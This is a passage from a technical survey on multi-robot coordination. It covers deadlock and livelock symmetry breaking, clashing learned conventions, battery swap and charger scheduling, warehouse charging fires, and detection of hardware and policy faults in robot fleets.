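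Designers can limit how long each robot waits, but identical robots with identical limits will set off together, see each other moving and stop again, which turns the deadlock into a livelock. To escape, the robots need something that makes them behave differently from each other.

### Why identical robots can stay stuck

Two identical robots meet head-on in an east-west aisle with slightly more room on the north side. The eastbound robot sees the extra room on its left and the westbound robot sees it on its right, so their views are mirror images. Both run the same deterministic policy, meaning one that always gives the same action for the same view. The policy is to move toward the side with more room, so both robots go north and block each other. Both then see that the north side is blocked and go south. As long as the policy treats left and right alike and the views remain mirror images,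 the robots will keep choosing the same side as each other.

If each robot picks a side at random instead, they pick different sides half the time. The average length of the conflict, counting the round that ends it, is

1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … = 2 rounds.

If a round takes three seconds, the average conflict lasts six seconds. About one in 1,000 lasts more than ten rounds. The random choices must also be independent, because two robots that started the same random number generator from the same seed would keep making the same choices.

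Computer scientists have studied the same difficulty under the name leader election, in which identical machines have to choose one of themselves as leader. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) recounts Dana Angluin's 1980 proof that no deterministic algorithm can do this in an anonymous ring, where the machines have no identities. The machines start in the same state and run the same program, so in every round they send and receive the same messages, do the same calculation and finish in the same state. If one machine declares itself the leader, all the others do so at the same moment.

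The robots in the aisle face a version of this problem. As long as their situations are exact mirror images, a deterministic rule that treats left and right alike cannot send one north and the other south, because that would single out one of them.

One remedy is to number the robots. The lower-numbered robot takes the wider side and the other takes the remaining side, so the conflict ends in one round. Each robot has to know the other's number, so robots that can't exchange messages probably need visible markings. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, language-model agents that kept choosing the same target resolved the conflict in a similar way, with each taking the part that matched its publicly known role.

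Robots that choose at random don't need to be numbered, but they can't guarantee a result by any deadline. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that if a fixed number of coin flips always sufficed, a designer could write the flips down in advance and have a deterministic algorithm, which Angluin proved impossible.

A right-of-way rule such as "keep right" is deterministic, but it works in the aisle because it treats left and right differently. When each robot moves to its own right, one goes south and the other north. Such rules don't remove every symmetry, though. If four robots reach a crossing together and each gives way to the one on its right, all four wait. They need distinct numbers or random choices to get moving. If each sets off with a probability of ¼ in each round, exactly one does so in 42% of rounds.

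Real robots never have perfectly mirrored views, and sensor noise or a small difference in timing will usually break a tie eventually. But a designer who relies on noise can't control how long that takes, and two well-matched robots could block an aisle for some time.

### When a fault looks like a decision

A robot that infers a teammate's goal from its path assumes that the teammate chose that path, but a worn wheel can change the path even when the goal stays the same. Suppose a teammate is equally likely to be going to the left or the right station, and it drifts left. The probability of this drift is 0.8 if the teammate is going left, and 0.1 if it is going right on healthy wheels. An observer that assumes healthy wheels calculates a 0.89 probability that the teammate is going left.

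Now suppose a worn wheel would pull the teammate left with a probability of 0.8, whichever station the teammate was heading for. If the observer thinks there is a 90% chance that the teammate has such a wheel, the probability that it is heading for the left station falls to 0.52, and the observer has learned almost nothing from the drift. The observer would do better to wait for other evidence than to plan around a guess.

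An unfamiliar robot can cause the same trouble even when it works correctly. If it brakes early before every turn, a robot used to different teammates may mistake the braking for an invitation to pass.

Ye and colleagues measured the effect of assuming that a partner robot is healthy. In simulation, two fixed arms carrying a beam failed every time when the planner ignored the partner's joint limits, even without obstacles. They succeeded every time when the planner had inferred the limits from demonstrations. In one example, the planner that ignored the limits chose a movement that required a pose the partner's joints did not allow.

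The pairs pushing a rod, by contrast, always succeeded when there were no obstacles, whether or not the planner accounted for the limits. With obstacles, pairs whose planner ignored the limits failed about half the time. A wrong model of a teammate can therefore go unnoticed during easy work and cause failures only when the work gets harder.

One remedy is to infer a teammate's limits in advance. Another is to consider explanations for its movement other than its goal, and to leave more room when no goal explains the movement well.

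### Conventions that clash

Robots that train together often settle on arbitrary conventions, which may fail with a robot that trained elsewhere. Researchers measure this by comparing two scores. *Self-play* is a team's score when its members trained together, and *cross-play* is the score when members come from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define cross-play for two-member teams A and B as

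XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ],

where J(A₁, B₂) is the average score when A's first member works with B's second. If cross-play is much lower than self-play, the robots depend on conventions that outsiders don't share.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give a small example. Two players each choose an action at the same moment, and the team receives this many points:

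| | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Player chooses 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player chooses 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best pairs in self-play always choose 1 or always choose 2, and score 2. When players from the two kinds of pair meet, they score −2. In a large population with equal numbers of each, the average score is 0. Action 3 never scores more than 1, but it works with any partner. In an aisle, actions 1 and 2 might mean passing on the left and passing on the right, and action 3 might be a slow crawl that is safe whatever the other robot does.

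In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give limited hints about colour and rank so that the team can play its cards in order, for up to 25 points. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents separately with one of the best methods of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 when paired with each other. In one of these pairs, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner understood "play your second card".

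Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, removes the arbitrary labels that such conventions depend on. It shuffles the colours separately for each player during training, so a code that gives blue a special meaning doesn't work. This raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting which of their own cards they could play.

Players can still coordinate using real differences between their options. Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. If both choose at random among the nine, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one both can identify without labels, so it is the better choice even though it is worth less.

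Adding a third player made coordination harder. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), three separately trained Other-Play agents scored 17.36 in Hanabi, compared with 23.98 in self-play.

Forkel and colleagues have since almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi with a simpler method. They gave agents a bonus for keeping their choices varied during training, and afterwards had them always take their most probable action. The bonus makes agents act at random more often in training, so it is hard for partners to build an elaborate code. With a large enough bonus, two-player teams scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play. The size of the bonus mattered a great deal with five players. A small one gave 24.09 in self-play and 0.32 in cross-play, while a larger one, with a modified network, gave 23.73 and 23.59.

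In Yokai, another cooperative game, the method closed the gap only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

Two companies might also write different code for the same training method. To test whether this matters, Wolski and colleagues used 22 versions of the code to train 176 Other-Play policies for the game Yokai, and kept the 11 versions whose policies played well enough. The average cross-play score was 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions, so the coding differences did no measurable harm. But the test covered only one game and one method, and the companies would first have to agree on that method.

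An experiment by Hammond and colleagues more closely resembles road traffic. Two language models, one trained for American roads and the other for Indian roads, chose how to drive from descriptions of a scene. The first had learned to move right to let an emergency vehicle through, and the second had learned to move left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same kind of model without the specialised training.

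Other-Play aims at *zero-shot coordination*, in which agents must work together the first time they meet, usually with partners trained for the same purpose. In *ad hoc teamwork*, the partner can be of any kind, but the agent can learn about it as they work. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea of ad hoc teamwork to Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and its formal definition to Stone and colleagues in 2010.

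Most of this research has used games. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extended it to robots that chase a moving target. Its method, HOLA, trains robots with an increasingly varied set of partners and surroundings. The test partners had learned by different methods and for different rewards, and the number of robots could change during a chase. HOLA outperformed all the baselines, including self-play and two methods that also train with a population of partners. The policies then ran on physical drones and four-legged robots without further training. A robot that misjudges a new partner during a chase can often change course, but a similar mistake may cause two robots carrying a beam to drop it.

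Robots that all run copies of one network avoid clashing conventions, but identical robots are also the most likely to get stuck in a symmetrical aisle. Small differences, such as a different number for each robot, can break the symmetry without changing the shared conventions.

### Would a few messages be enough?

It might seem that robots could avoid most of these failures by exchanging a few bits of information. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating. Agents with the same preferences can let one of them announce its plan and have the others follow, since none has a reason to lie. How well this works depends on the failure:

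| Failure | A message that could help | What the robots would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Starting too early | "I have a firm grip" | A reliable way to sense the grip |
| Livelock | The next planned movement | Delivery before the plan changes |
| Deadlock | "You go first" | A way to decide who sends it |
| Wrong model of a teammate | "My elbow has a reduced range" | A robot that knows about its own fault |
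| Clashing conventions | "I am passing on the north side" | The same meaning for every message |

The deadlock row follows from Angluin's proof, which covers machines that can already exchange messages. Two identical robots at a doorway could keep sending each other "you go first" at the same instant. Messages can help break the deadlock by letting the robots compare something that differs between them, such as a random number. If each robot draws a number from 1 to 1,000 and the one with the higher number goes first, they tie on average once in 1,000 draws.

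A communication channel without agreed meanings can be worse than no channel. Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The team scores 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can send him "on" or "off" without losing points. Pairs that train together learn a code and score 10. If Alice and Bob come from pairs with opposite codes, Bob is wrong every time and they score −10, although either could have secured 1 point by declining to play. Alice can also give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, which leaves the team with 7 whatever codes they learned. Similarly, a robot can take the time to hold its closed gripper where its partner can see it, which provides evidence that needs no code.

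Robots may use the same word for different things. One robot might send "ready" when its gripper has closed, and another when its arm has finished moving. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents with different interfaces to their tools still need a common understanding of how messages relate to actions.

A small communication channel may also add little once robots have trained well together. In He and colleagues' coffee test, LatentToM succeeded only one more time in 15 attempts with messages than without, a difference too small to attribute to the messages. Messages may matter more in unfamiliar conditions, such as when the robot arms pushed a block with uneven friction.

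Messages also create new ways to fail. If each robot waits for the other's "firm grip" message before lifting, and the link loses 1% of messages, about 2% of lifts will stall. Sending each message three times would reduce this to about two in a million if the losses were independent, but interference can block several messages in a row. The robots therefore need a rule for what to do when no message arrives. Lifting anyway risks dropping the basket, and letting go to start again takes time. A late message can also make a robot correct a tilt its partner has already fixed, which tips the tray the other way.

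Robots also have to detect when a message is needed. Hammond and colleagues note that the need may not be obvious in new situations, and a robot that has misread its partner may assign high confidence to its wrong interpretation. Routine messages avoid some of this difficulty because the robot sends them without first detecting a misunderstanding. They suit facts that stay true for several seconds, such as a firm grip or a known joint limit, but are less useful for a tilting tray, where the robots may have to respond before a message arrives.

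## Battery swaps, charging and station handovers

A robot can predict a low battery many minutes ahead, which makes it one of the easier problems to report to teammates. To keep a workstation busy without people, a fleet has to repeat the same cycle all day. The working robot estimates its remaining energy, decides when it will have to leave and calls a replacement. It then hands over the station, travels to a charger, swaps or recharges its battery and returns to work. A mistake at any step can leave a station empty or a robot stranded.

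### When to leave

A robot should leave its station when its remaining energy falls to

E_leave = E_travel + E_wait + E_swap + E_margin.

A robot's reserve for a battery swap is the energy it needs to reach the charger, wait for a turn and exchange its battery, plus a margin for errors. It doesn't need to save energy for the trip back, because it will have a fresh battery by then.

The robot has to calculate this in energy rather than minutes, because some activities drain the battery faster than others. The Walker S2, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH, can walk for about two hours or stand for about four before a battery is nearly empty (Edwards, 2025, *UBTech unveils ‘world’s first’ humanoid robot to autonomously swap its own battery*). Walking therefore uses about 0.83% of the battery per minute, and standing about 0.42%. Suppose the charger is 6 minutes' walk away (5%), the queue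 may take 12 minutes (5%), the swap takes 3 minutes at the walking rate (2.5%), and the designers want a margin of 7.5%. The robot should then leave at 20%, which would last 48 minutes standing or 24 minutes walking.

The robot must call its replacement even earlier. If the replacement needs 8 minutes to arrive and the handover takes 2, the robot will use about another 4% of its battery while standing at the station, so it should call when its charge is at about 24%.

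All of this depends on an accurate battery gauge. Gauges commonly add up the current drawn from the battery and subtract the total from its capacity, but capacity shrinks with age. If a pack has lost a fifth of its capacity and the gauge still assumes the original figure, the gauge will read 20% when the pack is empty, so the robot in the example would run out just as it decided to leave.

Some designers use a fixed threshold instead. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) simulates robots that recharge after any delivery that leaves them with 25% charge or less. A full battery lasts 160 minutes, so 25% is 40 minutes of use. Before each delivery, a robot also checks whether it has enough energy for the whole trip, and charges first if it does not. The estimate leaves out the energy a robot uses while it waits for a lift or drives to the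 charger, so a real robot would need a larger reserve.

Robots can also replan their trips to the charger at short intervals. In *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), drones share one charger on a moving ground vehicle. Each drone repeatedly plans to continue its mission for two more seconds and then fly to the charger. A central computer approves the plan only if the drone would arrive with enough energy in reserve. If the computer rejects the plan, the drone keeps following the last approved one, which also ends at the charger. The reserve covers the flight from the expected meeting point to the farthest point in the 95% confidence region for the vehicle's position.

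### Swapping and fast charging

The Walker S2 hot-swaps its batteries, replacing one while another keeps it powered. It walks to a charging pod, removes the spent pack, puts it in a charging slot and installs a fresh one in under three minutes. It can also plug itself in and wait. UBTECH says the robot chooses between swapping and charging based on the priority of its tasks.

Atlas, a humanoid from the American company Boston Dynamics, also changes its own battery. The battery lasts four hours, or two with heavy lifting, and takes three minutes to swap and 90 minutes to charge, according to the company's *atlas spec sheet* (2026). The Galbot S1, a heavy-duty Chinese robot, runs for up to eight hours and has two quick-swap batteries, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *Galbot S1 Breaks Industry Load Limits with 50KG Heavy-Duty Capacity* (2026).

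The American company Agility Robotics has chosen fast charging for its next humanoid, Digit 5, which should work for 90 minutes and then charge in nine. Agility calls this a run-to-charge ratio of 10:1, compared with 2:1 for Digit 4. Digit 5 won't need to handle loose batteries, but its charger will have to supply at least ten times the power the robot uses on average. At that ratio, a robot that averaged 500 watts would need a charger of at least 5 kilowatts.

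These systems are at different stages of use, and the Galbot S1 has the strongest claim to routine factory work. TechRepublic's *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* reports that CATL, the Chinese battery maker, says the robot already moves materials and picks parts on its production lines. Gasgoo's *Galbot's Galbot S1 begins operations at CATL's factory* reports that CATL supplies the robot's battery and has a partnership with Galbot, so CATL's account is not independent.

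Customers have bought UBTECH's Walker S2 robots, but MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says the company's partnerships with large technology companies are limited to pilots and concept tests. Boston Dynamics reported one completed Atlas deployment at the carmaker Hyundai in 2025 and a fleet due to ship there in 2026. According to The Decoder, the Atlas that sorted roof racks at Hyundai's Georgia factory in October 2025 was a research model, smaller than the version now on sale.

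Agility has announced Digit 5 and expects to give customers early access to robots with the new battery in the first half of 2027. Two months before that announcement, it had scheduled early units for December 2026, according to *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026). TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5, il robot umanoide lavora 90 minuti con 9 di ricarica* notes that the 90 minutes of work and nine minutes of charging are targets rather than measurements, and that Agility has not disclosed the pack's capacity or how many charges it will last.

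### How many robots the work takes

A robot's availability is the share of time it spends working:

availability = working time / (working time + absent time).

If Atlas works for 240 minutes and swaps its battery in 3, its availability is 240/243, or 98.8%. If it instead stays at the charger for 90 minutes, its availability is 240/330, or 72.7%. To keep ten robots at work, a fleet needs ten divided by the availability, rounded up to a whole robot. Before travel and queues, the makers' figures give:

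| Robot and method | Work (minutes) | Absence (minutes) | Availability | Robots needed for ten at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, swapping | 240 | 3 | 98.8% | 11 |
| Atlas, recharging | 240 | 90 | 72.7% | 14 |
| Atlas with heavy lifting, swapping | 120 | 3 | 97.6% | 11 |
| Atlas with heavy lifting, recharging | 120 | 90 | 57.1% | 18 |
| Digit 5, charging at 10:1 | 90 | 9 | 90.9% | 11 |
| Digit 4, charging at 2:1 | 2 parts | 1 part | 66.7% | 15 |

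The fleets listed in the table as needing 11 robots differ greatly in spare capacity. With Atlas and swapping, the eleventh robot covers only about an eighth of one robot's work, so it is free most of the time. With Digit 5, all 11 are fully occupied, ten working and one charging. If they share one charger, that charger is always busy too, because 11 charges of nine minutes fill the 99-minute cycle. Any delay would leave a station empty, and the fleet could never catch up. If walking and docking add three minutes each way, the fleet needs 12 robots.

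Agility's target of more than 20 working hours a day depends on the same overheads. On the published figures, Digit 5 would work for 21.8 hours a day. Nine extra minutes of walking, docking and waiting per cycle would cut that to 20 hours, as would 7.5 minutes if the walk also uses up part of the 90-minute running time. The charger would therefore have to be close to the work for Digit 5 to meet the target.

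When a battery swap takes only three minutes, the fleet may not need a replacement robot. If Atlas also walks four minutes each way, its station is empty for 11 minutes about every four hours, and Atlas returns to its own half-finished task. For many jobs, this would disrupt work less than two handovers.

### Sharing a charger

Robots that start work together with full batteries run low together. Suppose ten robots with the energy use in the earlier example all reach the swap station at once with 15% left, and each swap takes three minutes. The last robot waits 27 minutes, which uses about 11%, and then needs 2.5% for its own swap. That leaves about 1%, so another three-minute delay would strand it. If they had to recharge at a single 90-minute charger, the last robot would wait 13.5 hours.

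The fleet can stagger its station visits by sending some robots early on the first day. If ten robots each run for 240 minutes, one can go every 24 minutes, though the first will arrive with 90% of its charge left. Robots that lift heavier loads will drain their batteries faster and gradually upset the spacing, so a scheduler has to keep checking it.

Naveed and colleagues' scheduler does this by ranking the drones by remaining flight time. The drone k places behind the lowest must have more flight time left than

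T_R + T_E + k T_δ,

where T_R is the time needed to reach the charger, T_E is the interval between decisions, and T_δ is the time to charge plus a buffer for getting clear. If any drone fails this test, the one with the least flight time goes to the charger immediately, even if it could have continued a little longer. In the physical tests, T_R was 18 seconds, T_E was 1.5 and T_δ was 15. The drone two places behind the lowest therefore needed more than 49.5 seconds. If three drones all had 49 seconds left, one had to go.

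The same reasoning limits how many robots can share one charger when they all start with flight time T_F:

N = 1 + ⌊(T_F − T_R − T_E) / T_δ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Applied to Atlas, with a four-minute walk, a two-minute buffer and a negligible decision interval, the formula gives three robots per charging point if each occupies it for 90 minutes, and 48 per swap station. But the 48 robots would take a pack every five minutes, and each pack needs 90 minutes to charge, so about 18 packs would be charging at any time. Swapping moves the long wait from the robots to the packs.

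In simulations with four drones, the full scheduler managed eight charging visits without a clash or a breach of the minimum energy level. A version that enforced only the spacing between visits breached the minimum four times, and an earlier method twice brought all four drones back at the same time. The tests treated charging as instantaneous, so they don't show how the scheduler would handle long charges. In a simulation by Naveed and colleagues, 30 drones returned with about 3% of their charge left, which would be a risky margin for a humanoid with an ageing battery.

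The scheduler relies on a central computer, so it also gives every drone a place in the return order in case that computer fails. If no message arrives in time, the first drone follows its last approved plan to the charger. The others hover before doing the same, and drones later in the order hover longer, so they can still take turns.

Some fleets have too little charging power to keep every robot working constantly. The hospital in Siwek and Świetlicka's study had two 2-kilowatt chargers with 90% efficiency, which together delivered 3.6 kilowatts to the batteries. A robot on a delivery used 1.5 kilowatts, so the chargers could sustain only 2.4 robots in constant use, and better scheduling would not let a fleet of four work around the clock. In the main tests the robots worked much less than that, and a rule that held back non-urgent deliveries when the chargers or cleaning stations were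 busy was never triggered.

Fewer than 4% of planning papers on autonomous mobile robots addressed battery limits explicitly, according to a review cited in *Job Scheduling with Battery Recharging Constraints* (2026). Newer methods plan jobs and charging together. The planner in *Fleet-Level Battery-Health-Aware Scheduling for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) prevents overlapping bookings at a charger and penalises late jobs and battery wear. It also penalises the wear on whichever robot's battery wears the most, to discourage schedules that spare most of the fleet by wearing out one battery.

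### Handing over the station

LatestLY's *Agility Robotics Demonstrates Charging Ability of Its ‘Digit’ Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes a video Agility posted in April 2025 of one Digit taking over while another charged. Robots on Figure's package line also replaced one another. Moving boxes or packages suits such handovers because each item takes little time and the next robot can start with a new item.

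A half-finished task is harder to pass on. A replacement robot at an assembly station may see that a cover is in place but not whether the screws under it are tight. Repeating some steps, such as wiping a table, does no harm, but adding a second dose of glue may ruin the part. If the replacement wrongly assumes that the first robot finished, it may send a loose part down the line.

The simplest remedy is for robots to leave only between tasks, as Siwek and Świetlicka's did. The departure rule then has to include the energy needed to finish the current task. This makes little difference if a task takes ten seconds, but a robot whose tasks take 40 minutes might have to leave long before its battery was low.

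If the robot must leave partway through, it can send its replacement a record of the completed steps, the next step and anything unusual, such as a part it has set aside. The replacement should compare this record with what it sees, because the first robot may have logged a failed step as complete. An image-driven policy like CHORUS might work without a record, but only if all the information it needs is visible.

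The robots also have to agree on which of them is responsible for the station. If the first robot leaves as soon as it has sent its record and the message gets lost, no robot takes over. If both act as the one in charge, they may reach for the same part. In a safer handover, the replacement arrives and confirms that it has the record, the first robot puts down whatever it is holding and moves clear, and then the replacement begins. The first robot also needs a deadline for receiving confirmation, so that it doesn't wait until its battery is flat. If the deadline passes, it should leave the task in a stable condition and go.

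A fleet with well-managed batteries can still depend on people for some handovers. Siwek and Świetlicka's robots needed hospital staff to load and receive every delivery. Using two robots raised the share of late or unfinished requests by 0.37 percentage points compared with using human porters alone. No robot in these tests had to delay a delivery to charge, so the increase came from the extra work and waiting for staff.

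### When a swap goes wrong

A robot may fail to release the old battery pack, drop the new one or misalign it in the slot. The Walker S2's second battery gives it time to try again, but a robot without backup power could shut down with its battery compartment open. A robot stuck at the only swap station would also block the robots waiting behind it.

Neither Boston Dynamics' specification nor UBTECH's product page gives a success rate for swaps, and a fleet needs a very high one. Ten robots that swap every two hours make nearly 120 swaps a day. If one swap in 1,000 fails, the fleet will have a failure about every eight or nine days. If one in 100 fails, it will have more than one failure a day, and somebody will have to be on hand to deal with them. A second station would keep one failure from stopping the fleet, as would a charging cable that robots can use without removing a pack.

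A wheeled robot that runs out of energy can usually just stop, but most humanoids need power to balance. The article *UBTech Walker S2 Swaps Batteries Autonomously* raises the questions of whether a humanoid that ran out would stay upright and whether it would drop its load. The margin in the departure rule should therefore leave a humanoid enough energy to put its load down and sit or kneel if it can't reach the charger.

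### Fires at the charger

A damaged or overheated lithium-ion cell can heat itself until it burns, and can ignite the cells around it. A swap station keeps many packs close together, often while they are charging. It also handles packs that robots may have dropped, so the fleet needs a way to set aside a pack that may be damaged instead of charging it.

The best-documented fire at a robotic warehouse destroyed the British online grocer Ocado's site in Andover in February 2019. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *OCADO FIRE CONTRIBUTORY FACTORS* (2019) attributes the ignition to arcing, a discharge of electricity through the air, while a robot was charging, rather than to a lithium pack. BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* (2019) reports that investigators found a fault in the charging unit had set fire to the robot's plastic lid.

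The fire authority's timeline shows how a small fire became a total loss:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | The fire starts; the detection system does not work as designed |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire, and staff try to put it out themselves |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers come on; staff later turn them off for five minutes, and the fire grows significantly |
| About an hour after ignition | Staff turn the sprinklers back on and call the fire service |

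The robots ran on top of a dense storage grid that people could not enter, so firefighters could not reach the source of the fire. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019) reports that the building burned for four days and that Ocado put the cost at £100 million. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority concluded in a later report that, given the earlier delays and errors, firefighters could not have saved the building.

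At Andover, an engineer noticed the fire when the detectors had failed, but staff delayed calling the fire service and turned off the sprinklers. An unattended site would need detectors at each charger that automatically cut the power and alert the fire service. Ocado removed the plastic lids and added local smoke detectors and heat sensors. It also told investors that it had used the faulty type of charger only at Andover, according to InternetRetailing's *Ocado reveals robot battery charger caused Andover warehouse fire*.

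A fire at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, in July 2021 had a different cause. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes it to a collision between three robots and does not mention batteries or charging. About 800 staff left the building, and around 100 firefighters attended, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, and the site was running again two days later. Ocado attributes this to fire measures that it had mostly introduced after its 2019 safety review.

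## Finding faults: self-diagnosis and detection by teammates

A battery gauge lets a fleet plan for a low battery well in advance, but no gauge measures most faults, such as a worn gearbox, a loose cable, or a policy that starts closing the gripper on empty air. Without human oversight, either the robot must detect the fault itself (self-diagnosis) or its teammates must (peer detection).

After detecting a fault, the fleet has to identify which part of which robot is responsible, and respond. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* points out that detection, diagnosis and response depend on each other. A robot can diagnose only a fault it has detected, and without a person to inspect the part, the best evidence for a diagnosis is whether the repair works. If an arm keeps missing packages and recalibrating its camera fixes the problem, the camera was probably at fault.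 If the arm still misses, the robot has to consider another cause, such as a loose wrist.

### Comparing measurements with predictions

Robots can detect many hardware faults from residuals. A residual is the difference between what a model predicts and what the sensors measure (as defined in Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017, *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*). For a joint, the model can predict position from recent commands, motor current from load and acceleration, and temperature from how hard the motor has been working.

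Suppose the elbow motor should draw 4 amps to lift a known box, but the sensor measures 4.9, a residual of 0.9 amps. If the noise in a healthy joint has a standard deviation of 0.2 amps, designers might set the alarm threshold at three standard deviations, or 0.6 amps, and this joint would trigger the alarm.

A healthy joint also crosses that threshold about 0.27% of the time if the noise follows a normal distribution. With 100 measurements a second, this causes a false alarm roughly every four seconds. Requiring three crossings in a row reduces the rate to about one every six days, and delays a real alarm by only a few hundredths of a second. This assumes that the noise is independent from one measurement to the next. A disturbance that lasts for many measurements would still cause false alarms, so a real robot may have to wait longer before raising an alarm.

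Several residuals together help to identify the fault:

| Residuals | Likely cause | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Current too high, position correct | Friction in a worn gearbox | A heavier load than the model assumes |
| Current near zero, joint not moving | A broken motor connection | A failed motor controller |
| Position reading jumps, current normal | A faulty position sensor | A loose cable to the sensor |
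| Temperature too high, current normal | Blocked cooling | A faulty temperature sensor |

The robot can often distinguish between two possible causes by running a test. If the elbow still draws too much current with an empty gripper, the load is not the cause. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) describes earlier systems that use preprogrammed tests this way.

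Gradual wear is harder to detect than a sudden break. Suppose a motor needs 1% more current each week, and the robot recalibrates its model every week to match recent measurements. The residual never exceeds 1%, but after a year the motor draws 68% more current than it did when new. Keeping the original model as a second reference would reveal the change.

Designers also have to decide how worn a robot should be before it withdraws, because withdrawing at the first sign of wear wastes working time, but a robot that waits too long may fail far from help. O'Keeffe's own system aims to flag a robot when a motor or sensor has declined to about 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It compares short recordings of the robots' behaviour and stores those that indicated a fault. In simulations with up to 20 wheeled robots that all wore out at different rates, the swarm's average performance was between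 70% and 97% of what it achieved in perfect conditions. The system also prevented robots from failing in the field in most of the cases tested.

### When the hardware works and the policy fails

A learned policy can fail even when every motor follows its commands exactly, for example by putting a package down beside the conveyor. The joint residuals would look normal, and for tasks like folding a towel, nobody has a formula for the correct next movement to compare against. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs that a policy is failing.

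One sign of failure is in the policy's internal features, the numbers a network computes as it turns images into actions. *SAFE* (2025) found that when a VLA fails, these features tend to fall in the same region even when the tasks differ. A small additional network, trained on successful and failed attempts, turns the features into a failure score. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond because the VLA has already computed the features.

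*SAFE* sets a threshold for the score by conformal prediction. In a simple version, designers record the highest score in each of 99 successful attempts and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of these. A new successful attempt then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. *SAFE* uses a threshold that changes during the task, since a score that is normal near the end may indicate a problem at the start. The 5% guarantee holds only if the new attempts come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, and it does not limit how many failures the monitor will miss.

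On simulated tasks not seen in training, the detector scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one 78% of the time on average, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. One version of *SAFE* also did best in tests on a physical arm, which covered 13 tasks, three of them held out of training.

Examples of failures are hard to collect, and no collection covers every way a robot can fail. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a detector, FAIL-Detect, on successes alone in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* They tested it with policies that generate actions by diffusion or flow matching. In the version that performed most consistently, a network learns to transform observations from successful attempts into ordinary random noise. When the robot sees something unfamiliar, the transformed numbers tend to be unusually large, so the detector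 uses the sum of their squares as the failure score.

FAIL-Detect reached a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on physical robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes accepted, so guessing would give 50%. Each figure takes the best result from several scoring methods in each setting and averages those results, so a designer who had to choose one method in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

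A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, but a fault detector may flag the attempt anyway. The researchers tested the physical robots on folding towels and cleaning up spills. Some attempts involved a green towel, or a crumpled towel beside a blue spatula, neither of which had appeared in training. With thresholds set in familiar scenes, some versions of the detector flagged nearly every one of these attempts, including successful ones. The researchers note that many of the successes were slow or jerky and might deserve a warning. But a fleet that stopped whenever it met an unfamiliar object would get little done.

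A policy that keeps changing its plan may also be failing. Many VLAs predict a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then predict again, so successive plans overlap. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the overlapping parts disagree, relative to the size of the movement. Suppose the old plan would put the hand at 12, 14 and 16 centimetres over the next three steps, and the new one puts it at 12, 11 and 10. The average disagreement is 3 centimetres and the new plan covers 2, so the score is 1.5. The same disagreement during a 20-centimetre sweep would score 0.15.

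A robot may have a good reason to change its plan once, so *VLA-FAIL* averages the score over time, giving each new value a weight of 10%. It also raises an alarm if the policy's internal features are far from those in the training data. Plan changes were better for detecting jerky movements, while unusual features were better for detecting a robot that repeated the same failed action. In tests with two VLAs on six physical tasks, combining the two signals was more reliable than using either alone and added at most 3 milliseconds to each prediction. The method can still miss a robot that confidently stops too early or ignores its instruction, because its features and plans may both look normal.

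Checking progress could catch some of those cases. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, estimate how much of a task remains from a weighted sum of the VLA's internal features. They compare this estimate with the time that successful attempts usually take:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where t is the time so far and μ is the average length of a successful attempt. If a task usually takes 20 seconds, half should remain after 10. An estimate of 0.8 gives a score of 0.3, which means the robot is well behind schedule.

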